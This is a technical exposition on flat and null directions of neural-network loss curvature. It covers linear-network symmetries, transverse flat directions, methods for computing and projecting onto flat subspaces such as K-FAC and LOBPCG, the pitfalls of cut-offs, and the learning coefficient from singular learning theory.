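Kühn and Rosenow trace the bulk to the symmetries of a linear network with the same layers. A linear network has many null directions, and ReLU turns most of them into near-null ones. To follow this change, they use hidden units that leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative values by 1 − ε, so the network is linear at ε = 0, a leaky ReLU network for ε between 0 and 1, and a ReLU network at ε = 1.

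A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output shows what happens. Let the neurons' incoming weights be (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both outgoing weights be 1. One null direction of the linear network rotates the hidden layer: it changes the incoming weights by (0, −1) and (1, 0) and the outgoing weights by −1 and 1. With leaky units, let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes of the two neurons on a given input, each either 1 or 1 − ε. To first order, a step t in this direction changes the output by

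t(s₂ − s₁)(x₁ + x₂)

The change is zero on every input where both neurons are on or both are off. Where only one is on, the size of the change is tε|x₁ + x₂|. The nonlinearity therefore breaks the symmetry only on these inputs, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the symmetry is exact for synchronised neurons. For standard normal inputs, the average squared change is about 0.36ε²t². At ε = 1, a step of the same length in the sharpest direction produces an average squared change about 16 times larger.

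Kühn and Rosenow show that, near ε = 0, the curvature along a null direction of the linear network is proportional to ε² for any depth, dataset or activation function. The linear network's Jacobian sends such a direction v to zero. The leaky network's Jacobian J differs from the linear network's by an amount proportional to ε, so Jv is proportional to ε and the curvature ‖Jv‖² to ε². But ReLU is at ε = 1, so whether the rule still holds there has to be measured.

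The measurement used a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, which has 460 weights. The targets came from a network with identical weights, so every residual was zero and the Hessian equalled the Gauss-Newton matrix. Averaging over the whole Gaussian input distribution ruled out a shortage of examples as the cause of the nearly flat directions.

| Number of directions | Curvature when linear | Curvature with ReLU |
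|---|---|---|
| 20 (rescalings) | Zero | Zero |
| 377 (other symmetries of the linear network) | Zero | Small |
| 3 (one for each output) | Zero | Large |
| 60 (entries of the 3-by-20 input-output matrix) | Large | Large |

Almost all of the bulk eigenvalues scaled as ε² up to ReLU. For this two-layer network, Kühn and Rosenow derive the next correction, of order ε⁴, and show that it vanishes only if the eigenvector stays entirely within the linear network's null space. The absence of a visible correction is therefore evidence that the ReLU network's bulk directions are still very nearly the linear network's null directions.

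The three exceptions arise because ReLU activations are never negative. The gradient of each output with respect to the weights therefore has a nonzero average over inputs, and each average adds one large eigenvalue. Softmax reduces the number of large eigenvalues by one, because only differences between outputs matter. The eigenvectors of these outliers can extend outside the linear network's sharp directions. In a one-output example that Kühn and Rosenow solve for very wide layers, half of the squared length of the sharpest eigenvector lies in the linear network's null space, so not every direction in that null space is flat for the ReLU network.

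Depth also weakens the match. With one more hidden layer of 20 units, most bulk eigenvalues stopped following the ε² rule before the activation reached ReLU, and even the sharp eigenvectors had about a fifth of their squared length in the linear network's null space.

### What an overlap is worth

To compare the two networks' directions, Kühn and Rosenow project each eigenvector of the ReLU network's Hessian onto the linear network's null space and use the squared length of the projection as the overlap. An overlap of 1 means the eigenvector lies entirely inside the null space, and 0 means it is perpendicular to that space.

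A high overlap with the null space is weak evidence of alignment when the null space fills most of weight space, because a random direction has an average overlap equal to the fraction of dimensions the null space occupies. This average is 400/460, or 0.87, in the 460-weight network. In the CIFAR-10 classifier it is 0.998, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so a bulk eigenvector with an overlap of 0.998 is no better aligned than a random direction. The overlaps of the sharp directions are the informative measurements, because an overlap near zero almost never occurs by chance.

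For the CIFAR-10 comparison, Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the images before training so that 100 input directions, which carry 90% of the variance, had equal variance and the others had much less. After training, they removed the ReLUs and kept the weights. The resulting linear network should have 100 × 9 = 900 sharp directions. Its remaining directions come from several sources.

| Source of flatness in the linear comparison network | Directions |
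|---|---|
| Inserting invertible matrices between layers | 32,768 |
| First-layer changes that the later layers discard | 350,336 |
| Softmax shifts | 128 |
| Input directions with little variance | 26,748 |
| Total | 409,980 |

Most of the flatness comes from the second row. The linear network passes 128 hidden values on to only nine independent outputs, so it discards most changes to those values.

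In the trained ReLU network, the 900 sharpest eigenvectors had almost no overlap with this space, apart from nine outliers, one fewer than the number of classes. Computing all the eigenvectors was not feasible, so Kühn and Rosenow computed the top 5,000 and found that they cover 95% of the linear network's 900-dimensional sharp subspace, whereas 5,000 random directions would cover about 1.2%. The other 405,880 eigenvectors cover the remaining 5%, or 45 dimensions. On average, each has 0.0001 of its squared length in the sharp subspace, about a twentieth of what a random direction has. Some may have much more than this average, but there cannot be many of them.

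The match was weaker on ordinary images. When the inputs kept their original variances, coverage fell to 88% and the spectrum had no visible break at the 900th eigenvalue. The network also reached only 53% accuracy, which is normal for a plain fully connected network on this task but far below what better architectures achieve.

A small convolutional network, which slides a short filter along its input, provides a test in which high overlap is informative. If the input wraps around at its ends, a linear version with a filter of length 11 has 11 symmetry directions out of 201. An ordinary input with two ends breaks all but one of these symmetries. Kühn and Rosenow found that the 11 flattest eigenvectors still had overlaps near 1 with the original 11 directions, compared with 0.055 expected by chance.

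### A nearby network with a symmetric Hessian

Arjevani uses a slightly altered version of the original problem as the reference, rather than a linear network. He changes the problem, for example by removing a bias or moving the class centres, until the Hessian becomes highly symmetric. This symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be equal or zero, and undoing the change moves them apart by a limited amount.

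This symmetry is a property of the Hessian, and the weights may not share it. For example, the function v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃ has the same Hessian at every point, with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Exchanging any two coordinates leaves this matrix unchanged, even at the point (1, 2, 3), which every such exchange moves. The eigenvalues are 2, −1 and −1. The value −1 repeats because an exchange that leaves the Hessian unchanged maps each eigenvector to an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Considering only exchanges that leave the point (1, 2, 3) in place would not predict this repetition, since there are none.

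In a network, these invariances can come from the network and the data together. Swapping the two input coordinates leaves the two Gaussian clouds looking the same. In the 18-parameter network, swapping the two columns of a change to the first-layer weights compensates for the swapped inputs, so the Hessian stays the same. Arjevani finds further invariances after restricting the two final biases to move together, which leaves 17 parameters. The six nonzero eigenvalues then form three pairs, with equal values within each pair. Letting the biases move separately splits two of the pairs, including the largest, which becomes the two separate outliers that Sagun and colleagues saw in 2016.

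With k classes, the reference has perpendicular class centres, and permuting the classes leaves the data distribution unchanged. This symmetry forces some eigenvalues to occur k − 1 times. Moving the centres to random positions splits one such eigenvalue into k − 1 separate outliers, which explains why the number of outliers follows the number of classes. Arjevani proves the details for weights he constructs to classify optimally. With 15 classes, the reference network has 1,800 weights and 960 null directions. In general, only about 2k eigenvalues stay away from zero as k grows.

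On real data the symmetry is approximate and harder to see. Eigenvalues depend on how we measure length in weight space, so a symmetry of the Hessian may not be visible in them under the usual Euclidean measure. For the last layers of a network trained on MNIST, Arjevani constructs a measure suited to permuting the ten digits. The eigenvalues fall in narrow bands under this measure and in looser clusters under the Euclidean one. Null directions, by contrast, are null under every measure of length.

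### Transverse flat directions

The number of null directions that come from rescaling hidden neurons grows in proportion to the width h. The number of directions in the bulk grows as h², because a layer between two hidden layers of width h has h² weights. Arjevani attributes much of the difference to transverse flat directions, which leave the output unchanged but do not come from rescaling or any other symmetry of the weights.

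They are easiest to find when the second hidden layer never switches off. Take a ReLU network with h inputs, two hidden layers of width h and one output, and suppose that all the weights and biases entering the second hidden layer are positive. The first hidden layer outputs no negative values, so every neuron in the second is always on. If a is the output of the first hidden layer, the network computes

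W₃(W₂a + b₂) + b₃

The layer Jacobian is therefore W₃ for every input. By the rule in the previous section, adding a matrix D to W₂ is a null change if each of D's h columns is perpendicular to W₃. This gives h − 1 free dimensions per column and h(h − 1) in total. The outputs stay exactly constant on all inputs as long as the weights entering the second layer remain positive.

Changes to the biases add another h transverse directions, for a total of h². With h = 100, the network has 20,301 weights and biases. The Gauss-Newton matrix has at least 10,200 null directions, of which 200 are rescalings and 10,000 are transverse. Arjevani proves that, for any data and loss, the Hessian itself has at least 9,900 null directions at almost every point of this region, even where the gradient is not zero.

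Requiring every second-layer neuron to be always on is restrictive. If neurons switch on and off, the effective W₃ differs between inputs, so D must satisfy a separate condition for each pattern of active neurons. The result also depends on ReLU being exactly linear when it is on, so these directions are no longer null with GELU, a smooth alternative common in transformers.

But a large bulk of near-zero eigenvalues does not depend on training. For a two-class network with random initial weights and a fixed number of inputs, Arjevani proves that the fraction of eigenvalues near zero approaches 1 as the width h of the hidden layers grows. Almost all changes to W₂ can be written as matrices whose rows and columns each sum to zero, and the average curvature along them falls at least as fast as 1/h.

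### Where the two accounts agree and differ

In both accounts, a shortage of examples is not the main cause of the bulk, and the exact weight symmetries of a ReLU network are too few to explain it. The accounts also share some of the directions they use to explain it. When the second hidden layer is always on, it acts as a linear layer, and the transverse directions are changes that the later weights discard. Changes of this type were also the largest source of flatness in the linear comparison for CIFAR-10.

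Kühn and Rosenow also agree with Arjevani that softmax classifiers have one fewer outlier than classes, but they explain the outliers differently. Kühn and Rosenow attribute them to the average gradient, while Arjevani attributes them to a repeated eigenvalue that splits. Arjevani also describes a single-output regression problem in which the number of outliers grows with the number of inputs. The number of outputs alone therefore doesn't determine the number of outliers in general, which is consistent with Kühn and Rosenow's count of sharp directions as the number of inputs times the number of outputs.

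The two accounts differ mainly in what they can predict. Removing the ReLUs from a trained network gives a specific subspace, which one can compare with the measured sharp directions without special knowledge of the data. However, the match gets worse with depth and is not guaranteed to hold in a network whose neurons switch often. Arjevani's method keeps the ReLUs, and one can use it to prove exact multiplicities and null spaces, but it needs a suitable reference for each problem, and most of the proofs concern constructed weights or idealised data.

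Neither paper measures the spectrum of a large transformer. Kühn and Rosenow expect their mechanism to apply to the fully connected blocks of transformers but do not test this. Arjevani analyses a transformer with a single attention head that learns to add an unknown constant to a number. It has 3h adjustable weights, where h is the length of its internal vectors. At the chosen solution, all but three directions are null, and the query and key weights are all zero, so the head attends equally to every position. We can't infer much about language models from such a simple case.

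### How learning adds sharp directions

Both accounts explain why most directions are flat. In *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) ask where the sharp ones come from. They break a task into separate requirements, each of which fixes one number cᵢ(θ) that depends on the network's function. If a network meets the first k requirements exactly, the residuals are zero and the Hessian of the squared error is JᵀJ, where the rows of J are the gradients of the cᵢ. If a further requirement adds a row that is linearly independent of the others, the rank of the Hessian, and of the Fisher matrix, rises by one, and one flat direction becomes sharp. Architectural directions stay flat however many requirements are added, because moving along them does not change the function.

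Ersoy and colleagues show this for linear networks. The count applies to single numbers, so learning what a person would call one feature can add many sharp directions. A linear network's input-output matrix is a sum of terms, each connecting one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Such a pair is called a singular direction. In a linear network with 20 inputs and 3 outputs, the Gauss-Newton rank is 22 when the weights have learned one singular direction and nothing else, 42 after two, and 60 after all three.

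Weight decay complicates the count because it adds curvature to flat directions. With weight decay, the two-weight network from the start has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + β(w₁² + w₂²). For small β, this loss has a minimum at w₁ = w₂ = √(1 − 2β). Its curvature there along the flat direction (1, −1) is 4β, or 0.04 when β is 0.01, compared with 1.96 along (1, 1). The flat direction is now only near-null, although moving along it still leaves the output unchanged to first order. Ersoy and colleagues show that, in general, the penalty gives curvature to directions that remain null for the Fisher matrix and have nothing to do with learning a feature. A count of what a network has learned should therefore use the Fisher matrix without the penalty.

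The penalty can also determine what the network learns. If the target in the same example is a strength η instead of 1, the best weights are zero unless η is greater than 2β, so a strong penalty suppresses weak features. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows the same behavior in deep linear networks. As the penalty falls, they learn the data's singular directions one at a time, and each one raises the rank of the weight matrices.

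## Computing the flat subspace and projecting onto it

To find the flat directions of a trained network, one chooses, in order, a loss, a set of inputs, a curvature matrix, a method for extracting directions from it, a cut-off, and a hard or soft projection. A difference in any one of these choices can make two analyses of the same network disagree.

### The loss and the probe inputs

The function-matching loss is the safer default because it has zero gradient and no negative curvature at the original weights. The training loss needs a correction for its leftover gradient. Huang and colleagues suggest replacing the training loss L with ½(L − L₀)², where L₀ is the value of L at the original weights. The replacement has zero gradient there, but its Hessian has rank one, so every direction perpendicular to the gradient of L counts as null, however sharply L curves along it. The replacement is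 therefore suitable only for short steps with frequent correction.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, a method for editing language models, remove the slope differently. They use the Bregman divergence

ℓ(f) − ℓ(f₀) − ∇ℓ(f₀)·(f − f₀)

where ℓ is the loss on one example as a function of the outputs f, and f₀ is the original outputs. Its Hessian at the original weights is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix, whether or not training has converged. For squared error the expression simplifies to ½‖f − f₀‖², and for softmax cross-entropy it simplifies to the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. The labels cancel in both cases, so this approach leads back to function matching.

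The probe set is the set of inputs on which the loss compares outputs. It should cover every kind of input on which the network's behaviour must stay the same, because directions that are flat on one kind can be sharp on another. *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing facts in language models, describes choosing the input distribution as choosing a metric for the size of a weight change.

### Working without the full matrix

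Once the weights have moved, the Hessian of the function-matching loss no longer equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Huang and colleagues then use the Gauss-Newton matrix because it has no negative eigenvalues and takes less computation to apply. Below, H stands for either matrix.

Most methods never write H down. They need only the product Hv for a given vector v, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Automatic differentiation computes it by taking the gradient, forming its dot product with v, and differentiating again:

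Hv = ∇(∇L·v)

In the two-weight network, the gradient is (w₁w₂ − 1)(w₂, w₁). For v = (1, −1), the gradient's dot product with v is (w₁w₂ − 1)(w₂ − w₁), and both its derivatives are zero at (1, 1), so Hv = 0. For v = (1, 1), the same steps give (2, 2), which is 2v. The Gauss-Newton product takes one pass to compute Jv and another to compute Jᵀ(Jv). Computing either Hv or the Gauss-Newton product takes about as much computation as one gradient.

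Products of H with vectors are enough to find its largest eigenvalues. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H, and rescaling it to length one each time, turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, because each multiplication stretches the component along that eigenvector most. The Lanczos method combines the vectors produced along the way to find several large eigenvalues with far fewer products.

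Finding the smallest eigenvalues takes more computation. Multiplying by cI − H instead of H, where I is the identity matrix and c is the largest eigenvalue of H, reverses the order of the eigenvalues. But each product then scales the component along a null direction by c and the component along a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature by 0.999c, so making the first 1,000 times larger relative to the second takes about 6,900 products.

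Huang and colleagues use a faster solver, LOBPCG, which minimises the curvature vᵀHv over k perpendicular unit vectors at once. Each iteration searches combinations of the current vectors, their errors Hv − (vᵀHv)v, and the previous search directions. They compare its computational requirements at k = 64 with those of handling the full matrix.

| Network | Full matrix | LOBPCG |
|---|---|---|
| 4,611 weights | 85 MB, 10 seconds | 1.2 MB, 39 seconds |
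| 22 million weights | 1.9 million GB, months to fill in | 5.6 GB, about 1 second per product |

For a few thousand weights the full matrix is the better choice, since it is faster and gives every eigenvalue. For large networks, 64 directions are a tiny sample of a flat subspace that may have millions of dimensions. To project onto the whole flat subspace, it is easier to find the sharp eigenvectors u₁, …, uₖ and subtract their components:

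v − Σᵢ uᵢ(uᵢᵀv)

The CIFAR-10 classifier has 410,880 weights and about 900 sharp directions. At four bytes per number, storing the sharp directions takes 1.5 GB, while storing a basis for the remaining directions would take over 670 GB.

### K-FAC

When even the sharp directions are too numerous to store, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) provides an approximation to all of them, one weight matrix at a time. Take a layer with weights W, incoming activations a and preactivations Wa. Draw a label from the model's own predictions, and let g be the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the preactivations. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The entry of the Fisher matrix that links Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is therefore the average of gᵢgₖ·aⱼaₗ. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

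E[gᵢgₖ·aⱼaₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ]·E[aⱼaₗ] = GᵢₖAⱼₗ

Here G is the average of ggᵀ and A is the average of aaᵀ. In matrix form this is F ≈ G ⊗ A, where the Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry Gᵢₖ of G with the block GᵢₖA.

*Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022) lists the method's two assumptions: derivatives in different layers are uncorrelated, and activations are independent of preactivation gradients. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that the factors appear in one order if W is flattened into a vector row by row, and in the opposite order if it is flattened column by column. If W is square, mixing up the two orders causes no size error, so the mistake is easy to miss.

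The eigenvectors follow directly. Applying G ⊗ A to a weight change D, written as a matrix, gives GDA. If Gu = γu and Av = αv, then

G(uvᵀ)A = γα·uvᵀ

so the outer product uvᵀ, a matrix of the same size as W, is an eigenvector with curvature γα. All the pairs of u and v together give a full set.

A pair is null if either γ or α is zero. As described earlier, a zero α comes from a linear dependence among the activations, and a zero γ from one among the layer Jacobians. If a matrix with r rows and c columns has m zero values of α and k of γ, it has mr + kc − mk null pairs, where subtracting mk avoids double-counting the pairs in which both are zero. Some editing methods, including AlphaEdit, use only A. Ikram and colleagues prove that the null space these methods find always lies inside that of the Gauss-Newton matrix. By the count above, the methods miss k(c − m) null directions.

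For a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, the savings are large.

| What one stores | Numbers | Memory at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 16.8 million | 67 MB |
| The full Fisher block | 281 trillion | 1.1 million GB |
| G and A | 33.6 million | 134 MB |

Projection doesn't need the large matrix either. Ikram and colleagues rotate an update Q into the two eigenbases, set the entries with high curvature to zero, and rotate back:

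U_G((U_GᵀQU_A) ⊙ M)U_Aᵀ

The columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and M has a one wherever γα is below the cut-off and a zero elsewhere. Swapping the ones and zeros keeps the sharp part instead. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do this to the weights themselves to remove memorised text.

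K-FAC can work with modest amounts of data because it estimates only two small matrices, and every token contributes to them. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, while Ikram and colleagues found that as few as 100 text samples were enough to preserve a language model's general abilities during editing.

Ikram and colleagues also compared curvature matrices on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained it on handwritten digits, then trained it on pictures of clothing while projecting each update onto the near-null space for digits. The Gauss-Newton matrix gave nearly as good a trade-off between the two tasks as the Hessian, and K-FAC came reasonably close to both. Projecting with the activations alone did clearly worse. This supports using K-FAC to protect a network's behaviour, but it doesn't show that K-FAC gives the correct number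 of null directions.

### Choosing the cut-off

Huang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of their 4,611-weight memory networks fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between sharp and flat directions. This makes a cut-off harder to choose. They used a relative cut-off, which counts a direction as flat if its eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest one.

| Cut-off as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue | Flat directions | Share of all weights | Largest second-order loss increase for a step of length 1 |
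|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% | 0.00000054 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% | 0.000054 |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% | 0.0054 |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% | 0.054 |

Whether most directions in this network count as flat depends on the cut-off. A relative cut-off is convenient within one network, but it depends on a single eigenvalue, so one new outlier can change how many directions count as flat.

One can also derive the cut-off from the largest acceptable rise in loss, ε. To second order, a step of length s along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λs², so a direction is flat when λ ≤ 2ε/s². Huang and colleagues use this rule to compare networks of different sizes, with s equal to 1% of the length of the weight vector and ε = 0.05. For a weight vector of length 20, s is 0.2 and the cut-off is 2.5. The limit also holds for mixtures of flat eigenvectors, because the curvature along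 a mixture is a weighted average of their eigenvalues. This type of cut-off is easier to interpret and compare across networks, provided one reports s and ε.

Ikram et al. and Merullo et al. instead rank directions by curvature and call the top ones sharp, taking as many as they need to reach a chosen share of the total curvature. The resulting split can be hard to interpret. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and 1,000 eigenvalues are 0.1. A 50% share makes only the first direction sharp, but a 90% share makes 801 directions sharp, and 800 of those have the same curvature as the 200 flat ones.

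Rounding error also limits how small the eigenvalue cut-off can usefully be. Single-precision numbers have a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so eigenvalues below roughly 10⁻⁷ of the largest may be mostly noise. The architecture's symmetries provide a way to measure this noise. The generator g of a neuron's rescaling satisfies Jg = 0 exactly, so any nonzero value the software returns for Jg is numerical error, and a cut-off below that level is meaningless.

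Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, distinguishes "sloppy" directions, whose Fisher curvature is small but stays above zero, from "dead" ones, whose curvature falls to zero at a definite rate as the weights approach an exact fit. A small eigenvalue at one point could belong to either kind, even if computed with exact arithmetic, so telling them apart requires measurements at several points along that approach.

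### Hard and soft projection

Hard projection keeps an update's components in full along directions below the cut-off and removes the rest. It gives a subspace with a definite dimension, which is needed to count the flat directions. But without a gap in the spectrum, a small change in the probe data can move many directions across the cut-off.

Soft projection replaces the sudden change with a gradual one. It multiplies an update by

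(I + H/μ)⁻¹

where μ is a positive number that takes the place of the cut-off. A component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ/μ).

| λ/μ | Fraction kept by soft projection | Fraction kept by hard projection | Loss increase after soft projection, in units of ½μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
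| 10 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

The last column gives the increase for an update with a component of length one along that eigenvector. The increase is largest at λ = μ and never exceeds μ/8, so even very sharp directions add little. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), where the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, soft projection with μ = 0.02 turns the update (0.3, 0.1) into (0.102, −0.098). Hard projection gives (0.1, −0.1).

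Soft projection needs no eigenvectors. Given an update q, the conjugate gradient method finds the projected update d by solving (I + H/μ)d = q, using only products of H with vectors. Huang and colleagues allowed 40 iterations per step for their 22-million-weight image classifier. A smaller μ protects the outputs better but generally needs more iterations, and it can remove nearly all of the update. With μ at 10⁻⁹ times the largest eigenvalue, their memory network did not change. With K-FAC, one can apply the same filter by replacing the zeros and ones in M with 1/(1 + γα/μ).

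### How the procedure goes wrong

A small probe set is enough to make directions null, because n inputs with C outputs give at most nC nonzero eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues measured the share of flat directions in convolutional image classifiers using 512 images per classifier. The last column of the table below follows from the number of weights and outputs alone.

| Width | Classes | Weights | Output constraints | Null by counting alone |
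|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 75,703 | 3,584 | 95.3% |
| 16 | 100 | 81,748 | 51,200 | 37.4% |
| 96 | 7 | 2,673,703 | 3,584 | 99.9% |
| 96 | 100 | 2,709,508 | 51,200 | 98.1% |

They report that the flat share rises with width and falls with the number of classes. The guaranteed share does the same, so the measured trends may partly reflect the size of the probe set. A flat share that keeps falling as one adds inputs to it is the sign of this problem.

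**Weights not at a minimum.** A slope changes the loss in proportion to the step size, and curvature changes it in proportion to the step size squared, so the slope dominates for short steps. With a slope of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.001, a step of 0.1 changes the loss by 0.0001 through the slope and by 0.000005 through the curvature. This problem is present when a step raises the loss and the reverse step lowers it.

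K-FAC treats each layer separately, so it misses null directions that exist only because changes in two layers cancel. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, the Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Dropping the entries that link the two layers leaves the identity matrix, which has no null direction. In the linear network with 4 inputs, 3 hidden units and 2 outputs, K-FAC finds the 4 null directions that lie within the first layer but misses the other 6. It also misses every rescaling of a ReLU neuron, since rescaling changes both incoming and outgoing weights. Computing Jg for a known generator g reveals the problem, because the product is zero even though K-FAC assigns g positive curvature.

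**Correlated activations and gradients.** An exact zero eigenvalue in G or A always gives a true null direction on the probe data, but a small K-FAC eigenvalue can be far below the true curvature. Suppose the activation and gradient components along some pair u and v both equal 1 on one example in 100 and are zero on the rest. The true curvature is 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies two averages of 0.01 and gets 0.0001. A direction that strongly affects the loss on rare inputs can therefore look flat. The EK-FAC variant keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly, which gives 0.01 in this example.

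**Eigenvalues that depend on scaling.** As shown earlier, rescaling a network's weights can change the nonzero eigenvalues without changing the number of null directions, so a count that uses a cut-off can change too. For example, two separate copies of the two-weight network, each with its own output and all weights set to 1, have eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0. Changing the second pair of weights to (100, 0.01) preserves the function but makes the eigenvalues 10,000, 2, 0 and 0. With a relative cut-off of 10⁻³, the number of flat directions rises from two to three, although the newly "flat" direction affects the first output exactly as before. A cut-off based on the length of the weight vector also changes, because that length grows from 2 to about 100. Rescaling some neurons and counting again tests for this problem. Giving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal length before the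 analysis removes this source of variation.

**Curvature at ReLU kinks.** As described earlier, automatic differentiation returns zero curvature for Arjevani's example, the average of ReLU(x − w) over standard normal inputs x. The true curvature shows up in the slope of this average, which is minus the probability that x exceeds w:

- At w = −0.1 the slope is −0.540.
- At w = 0.1 the slope is −0.460.

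The slope rises by 0.080 over a distance of 0.2, so the curvature is about 0.40. Automatic differentiation omits the contribution from the 8% of inputs that cross the kink as w moves from −0.1 to 0.1. One can detect this error by comparing the computed Hessian with differences between gradients at nearby weights, averaged over many inputs. The function-matching loss doesn't have this error at the original weights, because the residual that multiplies the missing term is zero there.

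### Checking the result

The most direct way to check a supposed null direction is to take a finite step along it, double the step, and compare the two changes in the loss.

| Doubling the step multiplies the change by about | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 2 | A leftover slope |
| 4 | Remaining curvature |
| 16 | A null direction, with fourth-order terms raising the loss |

If neither step changes the loss beyond rounding error, the direction may be exactly flat on those inputs. These steps should be as long as the moves one plans to make. After a long move, one also has to recompute the subspace. Ikram and colleagues did this in their LeNet-5 test whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

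The next check is to repeat the steps on inputs outside the probe set, both from the same source and from different ones. A small change on the probe inputs but a large one on new inputs from the same source suggests that the probe set was too small. Huang and colleagues constrained a network on 512 photographs of places and found that its predictions matched the original network's more often on ordinary object photographs than on sketches and artistic renditions.

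Finally, projecting an update onto the flat subspace should raise the loss less than projecting it onto a random subspace of the same dimension. A small loss increase alone is weak evidence that a method has found flat directions, because random directions can also have low curvature. In a network with 10,000 weights, 100 eigenvalues of 1 and the rest zero, a random direction has an average curvature of only 0.01. If the flat subspace has 99% of the dimensions of weight space, both projections leave the update about equally long on average, but the random one also keeps about 99% of the squared length of the update's component in the sharp directions.

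One can also match the random change by its effect on the network's output instead of its length. Huang and colleagues changed the weights of a network that controls a simulated four-legged robot until the robot's actions differed from the original ones by a set amount. The robot's reward stayed at its original level, while random weight changes scaled to alter the actions by the same amount cut it by more than half.

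## Measuring degeneracy that curvature misses

Measuring degeneracy by the rank of the Hessian counts every null direction as a free dimension. This is an overcount if the loss rises at fourth order along a null direction, or if moving along either of two null directions leaves the loss unchanged but moving along both at once raises it. Both problems can occur with only two weights.

### Three losses with two weights

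We compare the losses w₁², w₁⁴ and w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1. Apart from a factor of ½, the last is the loss of the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x with target zero. At the origin, the Hessian of w₁² has rank one, while the Hessians of the other two losses are zero. Judged by rank, both weights therefore seem free in those two losses, although w₁²w₂² is zero only on the cross formed by the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, as shown earlier.

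The volume V(ε) of the region where the loss is below a small tolerance ε gives a better comparison. For w₁², this region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, so V(ε) = 4√ε. For w₁⁴, the strip has width 2ε^¼, so V(ε) = 4ε^¼. For w₁²w₂², the condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε. Every w₂ satisfies it when |w₁| is below √ε, but for larger |w₁|, |w₂| must be below √ε/|w₁|. Integrating over w₁ gives V(ε) = 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

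| Loss | Hessian rank at the origin | V(ε) | V at ε = 10⁻⁴ | V at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | πε | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1 | 4ε^½ | 0.04 | 0.0004 | ½ |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 4ε^½·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 0.22 | 0.004 | ½ |
| w₁⁴ | 0 | 4ε^¼ | 0.4 | 0.04 | ¼ |

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the general law as ε approaches zero:

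V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. (Earlier formulas used λ for curvatures, which are written h from here on.) A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the loss is more degenerate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the loss a²b² as its simplest example of a coefficient that comes with a power of the logarithm. For this loss, λ is ½ and m is 2.

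For a sum of d squares, λ is d/2, so 2λ generalises the parameter count. By this measure w₁²w₂² has one effective parameter and one effective free dimension, although its Hessian at the origin suggests two free dimensions. At (1, 0), the Hessian has rank one and λ is again ½. The extra null direction at the crossing adds only the logarithm. Simple counting fails in a different way for w₁² and w₁⁴, which are zero on the same line but have different values of λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also makes this point with example losses.

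### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe defined the learning coefficient, λ, in 2001 as part of singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics for models with degenerate weights. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix never has a null direction. Otherwise it is singular, as neural networks are. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates it with each example. After n examples, most of the probability lies on weights whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the best. The negative logarithm of the volume of these weights is about λ·log n. This is the theory's penalty for complexity, and it is why people expect λ to be related to generalisation. In a regular model with d weights, the penalty is (d/2)·log n.

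Watanabe's coefficient describes the most degenerate of all the best-fitting weights. Lau and colleagues restrict the volume to a small ball around one minimum and call the result the local learning coefficient. They prove that it does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. The two-weight network fitted to y = x therefore has λ = ½ everywhere on its curve of solutions, including at (1, 1), where the sharp eigenvalue is 2, and at (100, 0.01), where it is 10,000.

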